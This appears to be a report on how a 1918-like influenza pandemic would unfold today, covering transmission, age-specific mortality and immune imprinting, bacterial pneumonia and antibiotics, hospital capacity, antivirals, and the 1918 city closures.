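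Other changes could push R up. Children now stay in school longer, and He and colleagues estimated that school terms changed transmission in England by about 30 percent. More adults work indoors with people from many other households. An ageing population has a smaller share of children, who usually have the most contacts, but more people in care homes, where infections spread easily. The net effect could raise or lower R and will differ between countries.

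Recent epidemics provide a partial check on how fast the 1918 virus would spread today. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* gives an average R of 1.3 for seasonal influenza over three decades and early estimates of 1.4 to 1.6 for the 2009 pandemic. These values reflect modern contact patterns, but also different viruses and existing immunity, so they do not show what R the 1918 virus would have now. Using present-day contact surveys and testing a range of values for the chance of infection per contact is more reliable than using a single R from 1918.

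### Speed and the final number infected

In the simple model, the share of people infected by the end, p, depends only on R0:

**R0 = −ln(1 − p) / p**

This equation does not include the generation interval. For a given R0, the same share of people catch the virus whether each round of infection takes three days or six, but the epidemic lasts twice as long with the longer interval. The interval does affect the predicted share when a modeller estimates R from the epidemic's growth rate. In the earlier example, the same death records gave an R of 1.7 or 2.5 depending on the interval assumed, which would mean final shares of 69 or 89 percent if everyone was susceptible.

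In the American surveys, about 28 percent of people had been ill. If those were all the infections, the simple model's equation would give an R0 of only 1.17, lower than the estimates based on the epidemic's growth. Unrecognised infections, earlier immunity and changes in behaviour can all help to explain the difference.

Air travel mainly affects how fast influenza spreads around the world, a process that took months in 1918. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* describes a simulation in which an epidemic starting in any of nine large European cities reached the other eight in less than a month. Once the virus arrives in a city, local contacts and immunity largely determine how many people it infects.

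The same review reports that even extensive restrictions on air travel would probably delay a pandemic by no more than a few weeks. The delay is short because infections at the source grow exponentially. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, stopping 90 percent of travellers delays the arrival of a given number of cases by about 12 days, and stopping 99 percent delays it by about 23 days.

Speed can still affect the total indirectly. A faster pandemic leaves less time to prepare hospitals or make a vaccine, and it may arrive in a different season. Air travel can also bring the virus to places that would otherwise have avoided it. A quarantine like American Samoa's would be much harder for a country with busy airports.

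## Who died in 1918, and what immunity and health had to do with it

Seasonal influenza kills mainly small children and old people. In 1918 adults between about 20 and 40 also died in large numbers, so a graph of death rates by age looks like a W instead of the usual U. If the virus was especially dangerous to young adults, a similar virus could produce the same pattern today. If the cause was the earlier infections or living conditions of people born around 1890, the next pandemic may affect different age groups.

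### Which ages died

Yang and colleagues counted 41,188 excess deaths over New York's four waves, leaving out infants under one. People aged 20 to 39 accounted for 55 percent of them, and people aged 60 or over for less than 7 percent. Deaths among people in their twenties were about three times as high as in the same months of ordinary years, while deaths among people over 60 were only 10 percent higher. Teenagers had the largest relative increase in the first wave, but people aged 25 to 29 did in the later waves.

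*Age-Specific Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Gagnon, Miller and colleagues, 2013) found that deaths by single year of age peaked at 28 in Montreal, Toronto and several other Canadian and US locations. In Ontario, 4.9 percent of the people who died of influenza were 28, compared with 0.7 percent of those who died of other causes. Families often rounded ages to numbers ending in 0, 2, 5 or 8, which may exaggerate the peak. But rounding should also have affected the ages recorded for deaths from other causes, which show no comparable peak.

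The 1918 pandemic did not spare old people everywhere. *A year of terror and a century of reflection* reports that more than 99 percent of deaths were among people under 65, which is hard to reconcile with New York, where people over 60 accounted for 17 percent of the excess deaths in the fourth wave. In Boyacá, Colombia, people over 60 had a higher excess death rate than young adults. *Risk factors for death from pandemic influenza in 1918–1919* (Summers, Stanley and colleagues, 2014) cites a Mexican study that found that older people lacked earlier immunity. Modellers who assume that the 1918 virus spared old people are relying mostly on North American and European records.

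### An excessive immune response

A common explanation is that young adults died because their immune systems were so strong. In a severe infection, signalling proteins called cytokines can set off inflammation that damages the lungs, a reaction doctors call a cytokine storm. Laboratory animals infected with the 1918 virus had similar reactions.

But teenagers have strong immune systems too, and far fewer of them died. In New York, people aged 20 to 29 had, per year of age, 2.6 times as many excess deaths as those aged 15 to 19 and four times as many as those aged 5 to 14. Differences in the number of residents of each age may explain part of the gap. Worobey, Cox and Gill (2019), in *The origins of the great pandemic*, see no reason why a cytokine storm would cause deaths to peak sharply at age 28.

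The animal experiments are also a poor guide to people in 1918 because, according to *Back to the Future*, they all used animals that had never had influenza, while most people in 1918 probably had. The virus may still have been unusually dangerous at every age, but that would not explain why it killed so many people in their late twenties.

### The influenza viruses of childhood

*Immune imprinting* is the lasting effect of a person's first influenza infections on later protection. Worobey, Han and Rambaut (2014), in *Genesis and pathogenesis of the 1918 pandemic H1N1 influenza A virus*, used it to explain the whole W-shaped curve of deaths by age. They drew on the family tree of influenza genes and on antibodies in old blood samples to propose the following sequence of viruses.

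| Born | Likely first virus | Age in 1918 | Proteins shared with the 1918 virus (H1N1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–1847 | H1N1 | 71 to 88 | Both |
| 1847–1889 | H1N8 | 29 to 71 | H1 only |
| 1889–1900 | H3N8 | 18 to 29 | Neither |
| 1900–1918 | H1N8 | Under 18 | H1 only |

The boundaries are blurred because children catch their first influenza at different ages. Worobey and colleagues assumed that half of 7-year-olds and nearly all 14-year-olds had already had influenza when a new virus arrived. Someone born in 1882 therefore had an even chance of catching H3N8 as their first influenza. Expected protection is lowest for people born around 1889, who were about 29 in 1918, and rises for people born earlier or later. Most infants had no protection, which fits their high death rate.

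Antibodies to H3 viruses were most common in people born around 1889. During the H3N2 pandemic of 1968, people over 70 had unusually low mortality, as expected if they had been exposed to an H3 virus as children. The low death rate among schoolchildren in 1918 is weaker evidence that earlier exposure gave protection, because children between about 4 and 14 survive many infections better than other age groups.

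Gagnon, Acosta and colleagues (2015), in *Is Antigenic Sin Always "Original?"*, doubt that the antibodies show which influenza virus a person caught first. Nearly everyone born in 1871 had antibodies to H3, although they were about 18 when the 1889 pandemic began and had almost certainly caught influenza before. A pandemic infection at any age up to about 20 may therefore reshape immunity. If so, the antibodies do not show that an H1 virus replaced H3 around 1900. Worobey and colleagues rely on that replacement to explain why teenagers were protected.

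Researchers also disagree about whether the earlier infection did harm or merely failed to help. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) argues that earlier infections led to harmful immune responses in 1918, which allowed bacterial pneumonia to develop. Gagnon and colleagues (2013) suggest that the harm was greatest for people exposed to the 1889 virus in the womb or as babies, which would account for the peak at age 28.

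Worobey and colleagues also considered a simpler possibility, that many young adults had never been exposed to an H1 virus. They cite an infection rate of 6.6 percent a year among working-age adults. At that rate, if each year's risk was independent, 36 percent would have avoided influenza for 15 years.

Even mismatched immunity was probably better than none. In Alaska, where some communities were very isolated, regional death rates ranged from about 1 to 38 percent of the population (van Doren, Steele and colleagues, 2025, *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*). Poverty and a lack of care probably contributed to the highest rates.

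The imprinting explanation is weaker if a coronavirus caused the 1889 pandemic. An H3 influenza virus could still have circulated in those years, but the match between the pandemic's date and the peak in deaths at age 28 would be a coincidence. Shaw and Gatherer mention antibodies to coronaviruses in the teeth of people born between 1864 and 1894. The antibodies don't identify the virus or the date of infection, so they can't show whether a coronavirus caused the pandemic.

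Bird flu provides separate evidence for imprinting. H proteins fall into two related groups: H1, H2 and H5 are in group 1, and H3 and H7 are in group 2. People born before 1968 were usually exposed to a group 1 virus first, while many born later were first exposed to H3N2, a group 2 virus. Worobey and colleagues (2019) describe work by Gostic and colleagues on two bird flu viruses that infect people. Most H5N1 cases were in people born after 1968, and most H7N9 cases were in people born before. In both outbreaks, the generation more likely to have been first exposed to a virus from the other group fared worse. Differences in contact with birds may explain part of this pattern.

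However, protection does not reliably extend across a whole group. *Mechanisms Underlying the Induction of Immunological Imprinting by RNA Viruses* reports that survivors of the 1918 pandemic lacked protection against H2N2 in 1957, although H1 and H2 are both in group 1.

### Tuberculosis and army life

Tuberculosis was common among young adults in 1918, and people with active disease were more likely to die of influenza. *The Relationship between Tuberculosis and Influenza Death during the Influenza (H1N1) Pandemic* found the W shape in case fatality ratios as well as in death rates. Young adults were therefore more likely to die once they were ill, which is consistent with many of them having damaged lungs.

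Tuberculosis could explain a broad rise in deaths among young adults but not a peak at one age in cities thousands of kilometres apart. The explanation also relies on higher death rates among men, whose tuberculosis mortality rose during the war, but Gagnon and colleagues point out that more women than men died of influenza in some parts of the world.

Military conditions cannot explain the peak either. The US figures that Gagnon and colleagues used excluded soldiers, sailors and marines, yet deaths in Philadelphia peaked at age 28 for both men and women. Army life did affect how many soldiers died. Summers and colleagues report much higher death rates among troops in New Zealand than among New Zealanders serving in the northern hemisphere, and suggest that crowded camps full of new recruits were responsible.

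### Did the virus kill healthy people?

Many doctors in 1918 thought influenza killed strong young adults as readily as weak ones. Wissler and DeWitte (2023), in *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic*, tested this with skeletons from Cleveland, Ohio. They examined the shinbones of 81 people who died during the pandemic and 288 who died earlier, looking for new bone growth, which can be a sign of infection or other stress. Active growth at death suggested poor health, healed growth suggested recovery, and mixed growth showed signs of both.

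During the pandemic, the estimated risk of dying was 2.76 times as high for people with active growth as for people with mixed growth. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 8.08, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Wissler and DeWitte called the result significant because they accepted a 10 percent chance of a false positive instead of the usual 5 percent. Only five of the pandemic skeletons had active growth.

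The researchers also excluded everyone without bone changes, because these people could have been very healthy or so frail that they died before any changes formed. They made up 41 percent of the pandemic deaths and 31 percent of the earlier ones. If most of them were healthy, then healthy people made up a larger share of deaths during the pandemic than before it.

The sample has other limits. It consists of unclaimed bodies, mostly of poor people, and the pandemic group includes deaths from tuberculosis and heart disease. It also contains no survivors, and *From Optimism to Opportunity* explains that frail people are over-represented among the dead of any age, so skeletons do not accurately represent the living population.

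Summers and colleagues had better data for this question because they could compare the dead with survivors. They used the military records of 218 New Zealand soldiers who died of influenza, pneumonia or bronchitis in the northern hemisphere and 221 randomly chosen soldiers who did not. After adjusting for other factors, they found that men previously admitted to hospital with a chronic condition, such as tuberculosis or malaria, had 2.02 times the odds of dying (confidence interval 1.02 to 3.97). Men aged 25 to 29 had 1.78 times the odds of men under 25.

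Soldiers with a recorded admission for chronic illness had twice the risk of dying, but 83 percent of the soldiers who died had no such admission. If chronic illness caused all of the added risk, it would explain only about 9 percent of the deaths. The army had already rejected many unhealthy men, so the share could be larger among civilians.

Soldiers first sent abroad between 1914 and 1916 had 3.4 times the odds of dying in the pandemic of those first sent in 1918. Long service may have weakened them. But the comparison leaves out men who were travelling home during the pandemic, and this may have skewed the result because the sick and longest-serving men went home first.

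Comparisons between cities only weakly support the idea that poor health before the pandemic determined how many people died. *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States* (Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell, 2011) found that cities with high pneumonia death rates from 1910 to 1917 also had high rates during the pandemic years. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 means the cities' rankings were identical.

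Those pandemic death rates include the pneumonia deaths that would have occurred anyway, and these alone would produce a correlation. When Acuna-Soto and colleagues counted only the excess pneumonia deaths of 1918, they found no significant correlation with the earlier rates. For excess influenza deaths, the correlation was significant but only 0.28. The higher figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting which cities would suffer most in a new pandemic.

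### Applying death rates to a modern population

Old people make up a much larger share of the population in rich countries now than in 1918. Multiplying the overall 1918 death rate by today's population ignores this change. *Age standardisation* corrects for it by multiplying the 1918 death rate in each age group by that group's share of today's population and adding the results.

The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. Both sets of death rates give 6 deaths per 1,000 people in the older population, but one is highest among young adults and the other among old people, as in seasonal influenza and COVID-19.

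| Age | Share of population in 1918 | Share today | Deaths per 1,000, young-adult pattern | Deaths per 1,000, old-age pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 40% | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 20–39 | 30% | 25% | 10 | 2 |
| 40–64 | 25% | 35% | 3 | 8 |
| 65 and over | 5% | 20% | 5 | 60 |
| **All ages, 1918 population** | | | **6.0** | **6.0** |
| **All ages, modern population** | | | **5.6** | **15.5** |

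In a modern country of 50 million people, the young-adult pattern would result in about 280,000 deaths and the old-age pattern 775,000. A modeller who did not standardise for age would predict 300,000 for both.

Standardisation assumes that the death rate at each age stays the same. If imprinting caused the 1918 peak, risk depends on year of birth, and there is no reason to assume that today's 28-year-olds would die at the same rate as 28-year-olds in 1918. *Age-dependence of the 1918 pandemic* (2019), a discussion paper for actuaries, therefore treats date of birth as a separate risk factor.

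For most people born between 1968 and 1977, now roughly 49 to 58, the first influenza infection was H3N2. For younger people it was either H3N2 or H1N1, since both have circulated since 1977. A new group 1 virus such as H5 might therefore be most dangerous to people in their fifties and some younger adults. A new group 2 virus such as H7 might be most dangerous to people over 58, who are already at higher risk because of their age. Modellers who don't know which virus will cause the next pandemic should model both age patterns.

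### Immunity to the 1918 virus today

Partial immunity to the 1918 virus would now be widespread. Gagnon and colleagues note that people born in the first two decades of the 20th century, who were probably exposed to the 1918 virus early in life, had high levels of antibodies against the 2009 pandemic virus. The H1 protein of the 2009 virus came from a lineage in pigs that descends from the 1918 virus. The 2009 virus has since circulated as seasonal influenza and been included in vaccines, so many people probably have antibodies that would also recognise the 1918 virus.

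In the simple compartment model with an R0 of 2, about 80 percent of people are infected if no one is immune at the start, but only about 19 percent are infected if 40 percent begin fully immune. Partial immunity would prevent fewer infections but could make many of the remaining ones milder.

None of this would help much against a new subtype. The strongest antibodies recognise the outer part of the H protein, which differs greatly between subtypes. Imprinting may give some protection against severe disease if the new virus belongs to the same group as the first flu virus a person caught, but almost none if it belongs to the other group.

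### Obesity, chronic disease and nutrition

Obesity was a risk factor for severe illness and death in the 2009 pandemic and is far more common now than in 1918. The 1918 evidence on body size is contradictory. Among the New Zealand soldiers, men with large chests had a higher risk of death, but overweight men seemed to have a lower risk. Only six of the 439 men were obese, too few to draw any conclusions about obesity.

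van Doren and colleagues analysed 2,724 Alaskan death records that gave height and weight. During the pandemic, people who died of influenza or pneumonia tended to be heavier for their height than those who died of other major causes. There was no such link in other years. This may not mean that extra weight was dangerous, because the records include no survivors. Influenza killed quickly, while tuberculosis and many other illnesses caused weight loss before death.

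Undernutrition also makes influenza more dangerous, and in India the regions with famine in 1918 had the highest influenza mortality. Suppose that obesity doubles the risk of death and rises from 5 to 40 percent of the population. The average risk then rises by a third. If undernutrition triples the risk and falls from 30 to 5 percent of the population, the average risk falls by 31 percent, which nearly cancels out the increase from obesity.

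These percentages are invented, and the balance will differ between countries. Better nutrition can offset little of the added risk from obesity in countries where few people were undernourished in 1918, but it could more than offset that risk where famine was widespread. Chronic disease is most common among old people, so recent death rates by age already include much of its effect. A modeller who uses those rates and adds a separate adjustment for chronic disease would count much of that effect twice.

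## What antibiotics, antivirals and hospitals would change

The US government's 2005 pandemic plan assumed that a severe influenza pandemic would cause more than 1.9 million excess deaths, a figure officials extrapolated from 1918. That is about 6.4 deaths per 1,000 people, almost the same as the American rate in 1918, so the plan made very little allowance for nearly ninety years of medical progress. Morens, Taubenberger and Fauci (2008), in *Predominant Role of Bacterial Pneumonia as a Cause of Death*, argue that planners should give antibiotics more weight, because most victims in 1918 died of bacterial infections that followed influenza. If so, a virus with the same biological effects should kill far fewer people today, at least where patients can get treatment.

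### Bacteria in the lungs of the dead

Influenza damages the lining of the airways, which lets bacteria from the nose and throat reach the lungs and cause *secondary bacterial pneumonia*. Morens and colleagues found signs of it in nearly all of the 58 lung samples from US military bases.

They also collected published results from 8,398 autopsies in 15 countries. Pathologists had tried to grow bacteria from the lungs of 5,266 of the dead and failed in only 4.2 percent, or 7.3 percent in the series with the most complete reporting. The printed counts do not quite agree, with 225 sterile lungs in the most complete series but only 220 in all the series combined. The most common species was pneumococcus (*Streptococcus pneumoniae*), which many healthy people carry in the nose and throat.

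The time from first symptoms to death also suggests a bacterial cause. Brundage and Shanks (2008), in *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, report that in most populations the median was 7 to 10 days and fewer than 5 percent of deaths came within three days. Klugman, Astley and Lipsitch found similar times in untreated pneumococcal pneumonia, but caution that this does not prove bacteria were the cause. COVID-19 patients often died weeks after their first symptoms, so a slow death does not rule out a viral cause.

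Death rates on American troopships are stronger evidence. Passengers and crew caught influenza at almost the same rate, but Brundage and Shanks report that 6.4 percent of the sick passengers died, compared with 2.0 percent of the sick crew. They think such gaps reflect the bacteria people were exposed to while ill. The crew may also have had some immunity from earlier in the year, though that would probably have lowered their infection rate as well.

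None of this shows how many patients would have survived without a bacterial infection. Sheng and colleagues studied lung tissue from 68 American soldiers (summarised in NEJM Clinician, 2011). All 68 had severe bacterial pneumonia, and 36 also had viral pneumonia with widespread damage to the air sacs. Antibiotics might have saved only some of those 36. The share of deaths that antibiotics could not have prevented may therefore have been much higher than the share of sterile lungs.

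Two thirds of the lung cultures also came from military series. The bacteria in civilian series were much the same, but people who were autopsied may not have been typical of everyone who died.

### A model of the virus and the bacteria together

Chien, Levin and Klugman (2012), in *The Anticipated Severity of a “1918-Like” Influenza Pandemic in Contemporary Populations*, built a compartment model in which people can carry pneumococcus, have influenza, or both. In the model, the virus has an effective reproduction number of 1.8 and infects 73 percent of the population. Of those infected, 40 percent have symptoms, so 29 percent of the population falls ill, close to the share found in the American household surveys.

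In the model, only people with symptoms can develop pneumonia. While ill, they pick up pneumococcus from carriers four times as easily as healthy people do, a value taken from an experiment on ferrets. Someone who acquires the bacteria during influenza has a 14.4 percent risk of pneumonia, compared with 3.6 percent for someone who was already a carrier.

Chien and colleagues chose those two risks to match New York's autumn and winter wave, so the match with 1918 does not test the model. The wave caused 5.3 excess deaths per 1,000 people. The team attributed 7 percent of these deaths to the virus alone, in line with the share of sterile lungs in the better autopsy series, and 93 percent to bacterial pneumonia. They attributed 71 percent of the pneumonia deaths to pneumococcus. This gives about 0.37 viral deaths and 3.5 pneumococcal deaths per 1,000. The remaining 1.4 deaths, mostly from another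 kind of streptococcus, are not in the model.

Conditions in rich countries differ from those of 1918 in three ways that the model can represent:

- About 40 percent of adults carried pneumococcus then, according to studies published in 1916 and 1917. In rich countries the share is now below 10 percent and often below 5 percent, though researchers have found 40 percent in The Gambia.
- Vaccinating children against pneumococcus has cut pneumococcal disease by about 45 percent across all age groups.
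- Antibiotics lower the fatality of pneumococcal pneumonia from 30 to 10 percent.

The table combines the model's pneumonia rates with these fatality ratios. All figures are per 1,000 people.

| Conditions | Pneumococcal pneumonias | Pneumococcal deaths | Viral deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% carriage, no vaccine, no antibiotics (as in 1918) | 11.74 | 3.52 | 0.37 | 3.9 |
| 40% carriage, no vaccine, all pneumonias treated | 11.74 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
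| 5% carriage, no vaccine, no antibiotics | 1.96 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 5% carriage, child vaccination, no antibiotics | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 5% carriage, child vaccination, all pneumonias treated | 1.08 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

Deaths fall by almost 90 percent from the top row to the bottom row. Lower pneumococcal carriage contributes most, cutting pneumococcal deaths to a sixth, while antibiotics cut them to a third. A poor country with good access to antibiotics but 1918 levels of carriage would still have three times as many deaths as the rich country in the bottom row.

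Doctors could also give antibiotics to everyone with influenza symptoms, before pneumonia develops. If 40 percent of people carried pneumococcus and there were no vaccination, doctors would have to treat about 34 people to prevent one case of pneumococcal pneumonia. With 5 percent carriage and vaccination, they would have to treat 343, and Chien and colleagues doubt that the benefit would justify the added antibiotic resistance.

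The model assumes that the whole population mixes evenly, so its results fit crowded places poorly. In its 1918 scenario, about 4 percent of people who fall ill develop pneumococcal pneumonia. At Camp Devens, an American army camp, 17 percent of soldiers with influenza developed pneumonia of some kind, according to *Secondary Bacterial Infections Associated with Influenza Pandemics*.

### How much depends on the viral share

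Viral deaths make up about three quarters of the total in the bottom row, and antibiotics cannot prevent them. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only 7 percent of the 1918 deaths were purely viral.

If the true viral share was 30 percent, which is compatible with the damage in the soldiers' lungs, New York would have had about 1.6 viral deaths per 1,000 people. Under modern conditions, pneumococcal deaths would be slightly lower than in the previous estimate, at 0.08 per 1,000, but total deaths would be 1.7 per 1,000 instead of 0.5. In a country of 50 million people, that would mean about 84,000 deaths instead of 24,000.

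Both totals leave out any benefit from modern hospital care for viral pneumonia. Oxygen and ventilators would save some of these patients, so the viral figures are probably too high where intensive care is available. But the totals also omit the 1.4 deaths per 1,000 from other bacteria. If antibiotics prevented two thirds of those deaths, about 0.5 per 1,000 would remain, and adding them would double the lower total. The number to add is probably smaller, because the streptococci that caused most of these deaths now cause at most 1 percent of pneumonias caught outside hospital.

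Antibiotic resistance would do the most harm where many people carry pneumococcus. If antibiotics failed completely, deaths would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 per 1,000 in the rich country, but from 1.5 to 3.9 per 1,000 in the country where 40 percent of people carry it.

*Staphylococcus aureus*, which Chien and colleagues left out of their calculations, may be a greater concern because some strains resist many antibiotics. It was a minor cause of death in 1918 but the most common species in cultures from people who died in 1957. Chien and colleagues suspect that treatment explains part of this shift, since patients who die despite antibiotics are more likely to have had a species that is hard to treat. Brundage and Shanks recommend that health authorities choose which antibiotics to stockpile based on local resistance.

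### Evidence from 2009 and COVID-19

In the 2009 pandemic, when most hospital patients could get antibiotics, doctors found bacteria much less often than in 1918. MacIntyre, Chughtai and colleagues (2018), in *The role of pneumonia and secondary bacterial infection*, reviewed 75 studies and found bacterial infection in an average of 23 percent of fatal cases and 19 percent of intensive care patients. Pneumococcus accounted for 29 percent of the infections in fatal cases.

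Across studies, the share of fatal cases with bacterial infection ranged from 2 to 38 percent, and many studies did not describe how or when doctors tested for bacteria. Cultures can also miss infections in patients who have taken antibiotics, because the drugs can stop bacteria from growing. At one Chinese hospital in the review, 65 of 68 pneumonia patients had taken antibiotics before admission. The low average suggests that antibiotics prevented many bacterial deaths, but some infections may have gone undetected. The 2009 virus also differed from the 1918 virus, so the share of deaths it caused without bacteria can't be applied to 1918.

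*Pulmonary Co-Infections Detected Premortem Underestimate Postmortem Findings* reports that autopsies of 55 people who died with COVID-19 found more lung co-infections than doctors had found through testing before death. Even so, COVID-19 killed millions of people although antibiotics were widely available. Antibiotics would do little against a new influenza virus that killed mainly by damaging the lungs itself.

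H5N1 could be such a virus. Chien and colleagues note that nobody knows how many human H5N1 deaths involved bacteria. Morens and colleagues warn that the virus may damage the lungs differently from earlier pandemic strains, though its effects might become more typical if it adapted fully to people.

### Whether hospitals could cope

Treating pneumonia lowers a patient's chance of dying but barely changes how many people need care. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, asked whether hospitals would run short of beds and whether stockpiled antiviral drugs would prevent that. Rich countries have typically aimed to store enough antivirals for 25 percent of their population, and much of that stock is near expiry.

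Gavish and Huppert scaled weekly excess deaths from the 1918, 1957 and 1968 pandemics to the 2015 US population and converted them into demand for hospital beds. They assumed that 10 percent of hospital patients die and that each patient stays four days. Each death therefore represents ten admissions and 40 days of bed use, so 10,000 deaths a day would mean 400,000 occupied beds. For 1918, they used the West Coast wave, which was less sharply peaked than the East Coast wave, and treated it as if it had struck the whole country at once. Peak demand was well into the millions of beds.

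They also ran a compartment model on three CDC planning scenarios, each with 25 percent of Americans falling ill in about six weeks. In the very severe scenario, 12 percent of the sick, or about 9.6 million people, need hospital care. If they were spread evenly over the six weeks, they would fill more than 900,000 beds a day. But infections are concentrated around the peak, so the model's maximum is about 2 million beds a day.

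Gavish and Huppert set the limit of hospital capacity at 150,000 additional patients at a time, based on how US hospitals performed during COVID-19. They assumed that every sick person receives antivirals without delay and that the drugs prevent 30 to 60 percent of admissions. The table shows the results.

| Scenario | Share of the sick who need hospital | Peak beds without antivirals | Peak beds if everyone is treated |
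|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.25% | 210,000 | 84,000–147,000 |
| Severe | 6% | 1 million | 400,000–700,000 |
| Very severe | 12% | 2 million | 800,000–1.4 million |

Even if every patient is treated, demand for beds is still five to nine times the limit in the very severe scenario and three to five times the limit in the severe one. Demand stays within the limit only in the moderate scenario, which resembles the 1957 or 1968 pandemic. If non-pharmaceutical interventions also reduced R from 1.56 to 1.12, demand in the severe scenario would peak at 80,000 to 145,000 beds, just under the limit.

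Gavish and Huppert consider their estimates of demand a lower bound, because no country could distribute drugs perfectly and critically ill patients stay in hospital much longer than four days. Ventilators and specialised staff would also run out before ordinary beds.

Other assumptions would lower the estimated peak. If the pandemic reached different regions at different times, fewer beds would be needed nationally at once, although hospitals in each region could still overflow. Ten admissions per death may also be too many for 1918. If 30 percent of pneumonia patients died, as in the model of Chien and colleagues, there were only about three pneumonia cases for each death. A reconstructed peak of 2 million beds would then fall to about 670,000, still more than four times the limit.

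It is less clear which scenario a pandemic like that of 1918 would resemble today. Under Chien and colleagues' rich-country conditions, the US population of 2015 would have about 350,000 cases of pneumococcal pneumonia, only a third of the number of admissions in the moderate scenario. With 1918 levels of pneumococcal carriage and no vaccination, it would have about 3.8 million cases, not far below the 4.8 million admissions in the severe scenario. Hospitals would also have to admit people with viral pneumonia, other bacterial infections or worsening chronic illness, so the lower figure is not a forecast of demand. But it shows that a virus like that of 1918 would not necessarily put 12 percent of the sick in hospital today.

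Antibiotics would still help if hospitals ran short of beds, because many patients could take them at home. Brundage and Shanks suggest preparing packs of antibiotics and antivirals for home use. Patients who needed a ventilator would still need a hospital bed.

### How well antivirals work

The assumption that antivirals prevent 30 to 60 percent of admissions comes from earlier pooled studies of oseltamivir, the main drug in most stockpiles. *Association of antiviral use for influenza among non-severe cases* used the records of about a million patients outside hospital and found that those who received an antiviral on the day of diagnosis were only 18 percent less likely to be admitted. Doctors chose whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways.

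If the true reduction in admissions is 18 percent, peak demand in the moderate scenario falls from 210,000 beds to about 172,000, which is still above the limit. The drugs would have to prevent at least 29 percent of admissions to keep demand within the limit. But a stockpile can be worth having even if hospitals run out of beds, because an 18 percent reduction in the severe scenario would prevent almost 900,000 admissions.

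Starting oseltamivir once a patient is critically ill may do harm. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, randomly assigned patients to receive the drug or no antiviral. The trial included 443 participants who needed organ support (Sandercock 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). The trial team concluded that oseltamivir is ineffective in critically ill patients and very likely increases deaths within 90 days, according to the SGEM (2026), a site that reviews emergency medicine research. Earlier randomised trials had provided very little evidence, and a previous review that Sandercock cites had mortality data on only 74 patients.

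Australian intensive care units paused oseltamivir for such patients on official advice, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*. Patients and doctors in REMAP-CAP knew who was receiving the drug, but this is unlikely to affect a count of deaths. RECOVERY (2026), a separate trial in hospital patients, reviewed the results and continued to enrol critically ill people, so the question remains open.

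Studies without random assignment have found more favourable results. CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* reports a 31 percent lower risk of intensive care among hospitalised children who received oseltamivir. In another study, described by CHEST Physician, 1.2 percent of treated patients and 2.0 percent of untreated patients moved to intensive care. The patients in these studies were mostly less ill than those in REMAP-CAP, so both sets of results could be right. But the untreated patients may also have differed from the treated ones in ways that were not recorded.

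WHO conditionally recommends oseltamivir for severe seasonal influenza and a newer drug, baloxavir, for people with milder illness who are at high risk of getting worse, according to *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza*. Baloxavir appears to reduce the amount of virus faster, but resistance is more likely to develop during treatment, according to RECOVERY. In a randomised trial of 322 hospital patients, it did not significantly shorten the time to improvement. The evidence so far supports relying on early antiviral treatment to prevent some admissions, but not to replace hospital care.

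## What the closures of 1918 can show

*Non-pharmaceutical interventions* are measures other than drugs and vaccines that reduce transmission, such as closures, masks and isolation. The main historical evidence for them comes from American cities in the autumn of 1918. The United States had no national pandemic plan, so local officials decided when to close schools and theatres, ban gatherings or isolate the sick. The Census Bureau published weekly counts of influenza and pneumonia deaths in large cities, so researchers can compare deaths in cities that acted early with deaths in those that acted late.

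### Three studies of the same autumn

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch studied 19 types of measures in 17 cities for *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). They judged how early a city had acted by how many of its residents had already died. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50 percent lower than the others, according to CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*. Their total deaths were only about 20 percent lower, as Scientific American reported.

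Markel, Lipman and colleagues, in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (2007), studied 43 cities with 23 million people over 24 weeks. For each city, they counted the days between the death rate passing twice its normal level and the first major measure, which could be school closure, a ban on gatherings, or compulsory isolation and quarantine. Cities that acted within six days had a median first peak of 68 deaths per 100,000 people a week, 46 percent lower than the 126 in cities that took longer. Their median total deaths were only 22 percent lower, at 451 per 100,000 compared with 580.

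The strongest correlation that Markel and colleagues report, −0.74, is between response time and time to the peak, meaning that cities that responded later tended to have shorter times to the peak. Much of this correlation arises because they counted the time to the peak from a city's first intervention. If every city peaked 20 days after deaths began to climb, a city that acted on day 1 would show 19 days to the peak, and one that acted on day 15 would show only 5. Counting from the day deaths passed twice the normal level, the dates in their table give a median of 20 days to the peak in cities that acted early and 22 to 23 in the rest. Early action may still have delayed the peak, since very early action could also postpone the initial rise in deaths, but the correlation is poor evidence that it did.

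In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic in U.S. cities*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) fitted a compartment model to weekly deaths in 16 cities. The model let transmission change on the dates when each city introduced and lifted its measures, so they could simulate the same epidemic without the measures. They estimated that the measures cut total deaths by 10 to 30 percent. In San Francisco, one of the most successful cities, deaths would have been 25 percent higher without them, according to Medical Xpress (2007).

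### Why total deaths fell less than the peak

In the simple compartment model, an epidemic with an R0 of 2 starts to shrink once half the population is immune but still infects about 80 percent in the end. Temporary measures can at best reduce that total to 50 percent, a cut of about 38 percent, by slowing the epidemic so that it ends just as half the population becomes immune. Measures that stop nearly all transmission and then end leave most people susceptible, and a second wave follows if the virus returns. The estimates of 10 to 30 percent are below the 38 percent limit, which applies only if no vaccine arrives in the meantime.

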